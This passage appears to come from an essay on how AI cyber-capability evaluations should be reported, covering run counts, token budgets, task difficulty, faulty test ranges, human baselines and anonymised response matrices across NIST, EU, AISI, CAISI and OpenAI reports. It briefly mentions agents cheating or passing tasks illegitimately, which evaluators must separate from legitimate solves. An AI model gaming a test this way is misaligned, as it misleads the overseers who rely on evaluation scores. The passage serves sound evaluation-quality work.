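A companion guide, AI 800-2, describes voluntary practices for running automated benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presented it as an initial public draft, with comments due by 31 March 2026, so the final wording may differ.

According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft recommends that evaluators define their objective, document the settings, debug the evaluation, quantify uncertainty and qualify their claims. The draft also warns that "task environmental conditions", which would include a router fault, can shift results in ways the statistics may not account for. But it only recommends that evaluators "consider" reporting item-level results alongside averages, and it treats the release of transcripts as an emerging practice. A team could follow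 that advice without publishing anything that would let an outsider estimate a task's difficulty.

The Princeton researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement and use five per task themselves. Five runs are enough to reveal large inconsistencies, because an agent with a 50% chance of solving a task would get the same result in all five only about 6% of the time.

The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes agentic evaluations and the interpretation of results, the two areas where a misconfigured range causes trouble. For problems specific to agents, such as scaffold design and the configuration of the sandbox (the closed environment in which the agent works), it refers readers to other documents, including AI 800-2.

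Constantin reported in July that the testing process US federal agencies had to set up by 1 August was for classified benchmarking. Any requirements it includes on task difficulty, environment faults or human baselines may therefore be secret too.

The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further on some points. Developers that sign its safety chapter commit to evaluations with internal validity, meaning that flaws in the method do not explain the results. A misconfigured target would breach that commitment. Their reports to the EU's AI Office must compare scores with human baselines where applicable, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples can easily miss a problem. If a tenth of the runs involved cheating, there would be a 59% chance that five random transcripts included no cheating.

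Researchers published STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, in 2025. Under it, developers should report the uncertainty in their results and give a human baseline or explain why they have none. Cyber evaluators could adopt both requirements with little change. But neither STREAM nor the EU code requires a difficulty estimate for each task or a comparison of the target as designed with the target as deployed. A reader needs both to tell a strong agent from a weak target.

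### Results and agent configuration

An evaluation report should give the result of every run on every task, with the number of attempts and the budget. Without task-level results, nobody outside the team can refit a 1PL model, check for surprising successes or link the test to another one.

The number of attempts changes the meaning of a score. Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 short challenges at least once. If the agent had tried each challenge once, its success rate would be 91%. If it had tried each one five times, a 38% success rate per attempt would be enough to expect the same score, assuming equally hard challenges and independent attempts. The two rates are 2.8 logits apart. Irregular also publishes average success rates, which removes the ambiguity.

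AISI's chart of progress on The Last Ones is a good example of how to report uneven testing. Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 have 10 runs each, up to 100 million tokens. Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex and Sonnet 4.5 have 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only 5 up to 100 million. AISI marks the point on the chart where the number of runs drops and shades the range between the best and worst runs, so readers can see which comparisons are based on few runs.

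The report should also describe the scaffold, tools, settings and safeguards, because the ability estimate applies to the whole combination. It should define the unit of the token budget too. CAISI allowed one million "weighted tokens" per CTF-Archive task, counting output tokens in full, unique input tokens at 23% and total input tokens at 2%. An agent that writes 200,000 tokens and reads 20 million, one million of them unique, uses only 830,000 weighted tokens. A reader who compared CAISI's one million with AISI's 2.5 million tokens per CTF task might wrongly conclude that CAISI's agents had the smaller budget.

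Evaluators should also name the exact version of the model they tested. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards off. OpenAI then launched the model with tighter safeguards. According to Thesis9, it intended a more permissive version only for approved security users. The Zero Energy results are therefore a better guide to what those users could do with the model than to what ordinary customers could do.

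### The target and its difficulty

Every difficulty value needs a source, such as an expert rating, earlier agents' results or human solving times, and an estimate of its uncertainty. Irregular's results on FrontierCyber, its set of attacks on real software and hardware, show why a label is not enough:

| Labelled difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
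| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Judging by Sol's results, the first three levels are almost equally difficult, within about 0.2 logits of each other. In Astra's results, the Easy challenges are at least 1 logit easier than the rest, but the Medium ones are harder than the Hard ones. Some of this may be chance, and the labels might still be right for human attackers. But these results do not justify treating 39% on "Hard" challenges as more impressive than 30% on "Medium" ones.

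The report should list every known difference between the designed and the deployed target, including deliberate ones, and estimate how much each changed the difficulty. If the team cannot estimate the effect, it should limit its claims to the target as deployed. AISI disclosed that the Astra models effectively started from "assumed compromise", so readers can limit their conclusions about Zero Energy in the same way.

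The report should also record which copy of the range the agent attacked in each run, since a fault can affect one copy and leave the others sound. Constantin reports that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, a span of at most 96 hours. The median run took 15.4 hours and the fastest 5.3, so the twelve runs must have taken at least 124 hours in total. AISI must therefore have run some of them at the same time, presumably on separate copies.

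An evaluation report should list passes and legitimate solves in separate columns, and state how many transcripts the reviewers read and how they scored illegitimate passes. A finding of no cheating means little if readers don't know how many transcripts were checked.

A report should state whether each human baseline time comes from people who attempted the deployed target or from an expert's estimate. It should also state how many people tried, what experience they had and how many failed. An estimate is still worth publishing if it is labelled as one.

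Finally, evaluators should repeat the analysis without the tasks they suspect are faulty. Suppose agent A solves 6 of 8 expert tasks and agent B solves 5. If a setup error affected two tasks that only A solved, removing both tasks for both agents leaves A with 4 out of 6 and B with 5 out of 6, which reverses the ranking. Removing them only from A's results would unfairly count B's failures on them.

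Faulty tasks can distort other measurements too. The Princeton researchers found grading errors in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, that made agents look overconfident when they had been right. After they removed the affected tasks, nearly every agent's score for predicting its own success improved.

### Three reports from 2026

The table compares AISI's account of Zero Energy, CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which contains the ExploitBench results discussed earlier.

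| What readers need | AISI on Zero Energy | CAISI on GLM-5.2 | OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results, attempts and budget | Run counts, median times and costs for the Astra models | Benchmark averages, standard errors and budgets, but no task-level results | Benchmark averages, and a second score for GPT-5.6 Sol with looser limits |
| Agent configuration | Cyber safeguards and internet access off | Scaffold, safeguards and numerical precision of the model | Production safeguards off in the main exploit tests |
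| Source of difficulty | "Significantly harder" than The Last Ones, with no number | A 1PL fit, but no published task difficulties | A second set of more recent flaws as the harder test |
| Designed and deployed target | Extra initial access, with its likely effect | Nothing reported | An artefact of the turn limit, which concerns the agent and not the target |
| Passes and legitimate solves | A description of how the models got in | Passes only | Recent flaws, to limit the effect of known solutions |
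| Agents and builds | Unclear whether Sol also had the extra access | No record of builds | Both models attempted the old and the new flaws |
| Human baseline | Comparison with an earlier model | None for hacking | Comparison with an earlier model |
| Re-analysis | A planned version with two starting points | None | A partial one, through the new test |

Of the three accounts, AISI's describes the target best, because it discloses the setup error and its likely effect. Its weakest point is the comparison with Sol, because readers cannot tell whether Sol was tested on the same build as the Astra models.

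CAISI gives the fullest description of the agents. It used the FP8 version of GLM-5.2, which stores the model's numbers with less precision, because Z.ai appears to serve the same version to its users. It also reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores, in science and mathematics, to rule out errors in its own copy. CAISI doesn't report a similar check on the cyber targets, such as running a reference solution against each one. It must have estimated the difficulty of every task to fit its scale, but it published none of the estimates, which would take very little work to add to the appendix.

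OpenAI deals best with saturation and contamination, because it published GPT-6 Astra's much lower score on recent flaws alongside its perfect score on ExploitBench. This makes readers less likely to treat the perfect score as a measure of the model's limits, though the difficulty of the two sets of flaws is still not measured on a common scale.

A developer's report can give outside evaluators' results very little space. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is about 150 pages long but gives at most about a page to Irregular's independent cyber evaluation of the company's first open-weight model. A page has room for a conclusion and a few scores, but not nearly enough for the evidence behind them.

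### The costs of disclosure

Evaluators have good reasons to withhold some details, most obviously to prevent contamination. In July, NIST launched a testing programme, AITE, that keeps its test data from developers for this reason. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, researchers can contribute tasks, and NIST runs leading models on them and returns the comparative results.

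Constantin reported that David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, said the company's agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. Once strong agents solve a task every time, keeping it secret does little to preserve its value for measuring them, so evaluators could publish it in full. They may still want to keep a few old tasks secret as anchors for weaker or cheaper agents.

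A stronger reason for secrecy is that attack details could help attackers. Describing the router fault in Zero Energy endangers nobody because the network belongs to an invented company, but FrontierCyber tests whether agents can find unknown flaws in real products. A working exploit should stay private until the maker has fixed the flaw and users have had time to update. Attackers would learn where to look even from a report that only named the product and marked it "solved".

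Careful reporting also takes time, and a release decision may be made before it is finished. AISI finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra on 13 November, OpenAI published the model's system card on 17 November, and AISI published its results on 1 December. Repeating the twelve runs on a repaired range would have cost about $2,000 at the median price, but finding the fault, rebuilding the range and rerunning the tests could easily have taken longer than the four days between the end of testing and the system card. A sensible compromise is to send decision-makers the early result with a list of its known faults and the conclusions that could change, and to publish the full analysis later.

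### Anonymised response matrices

Evaluators can release most of what a statistician needs without revealing the tasks. They replace each task's name with a code and publish one row per run, as in this invented example:

| Agent | Task | Build | Run | Tokens used | Pass | Legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | R07 | 2 | 1 | 61 million | yes | yes |
| A | R07 | 2 | 2 | 48 million | yes | no |
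| B | R07 | 3 | 1 | 100 million | no | |

A second table can give each task's broad skill category, its difficulty estimate and the source of that estimate. Task codes must stay the same across reports, because outsiders can use a task as an anchor between two reports only if they can recognise it in both. A changed target needs a new build number so that readers do not mistake it for the earlier version.

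Such a matrix would make even simple comparisons more precise. On CTF-Archive, Opus 4.8 scored 48.4% and GLM-5.2 scored 39.3%. The 9.1-point difference is about 2.2 times its standard error if we use the published standard errors and treat the two scores as independent. But both agents attempted the same tasks and probably tended to fail on the same ones. If their results had a correlation of 0.5 across tasks, the difference would be 3.1 times its standard error. Calculating the actual figure requires the task-level results. CTF-Archive is already public, so CAISI would not need to hide the task names.

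Anonymity is weaker in small suites. If a developer knows that an evaluator has only eight expert tasks, it may use the token counts and the results to work out which code belongs to which task. Evaluators can round the token counts, or leave out skill categories that have only one or two tasks.

Readers cannot tell from a matrix whether its column for legitimate solves is correct. Somebody outside the team has to check it by reading transcripts and inspecting the target. Evaluators could give a few independent reviewers confidential access to both and publish what the reviewers checked, how many runs they read and where they disagreed with the original scoring.

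The same approach can keep hindsight from affecting a difficulty rating. Before the first run, the team can record the network plan and expected difficulty in a file and publish the file's cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file. When the team retires the range, it can release the file, and readers can check it against the fingerprint to confirm that nobody adjusted the rating after seeing the results.
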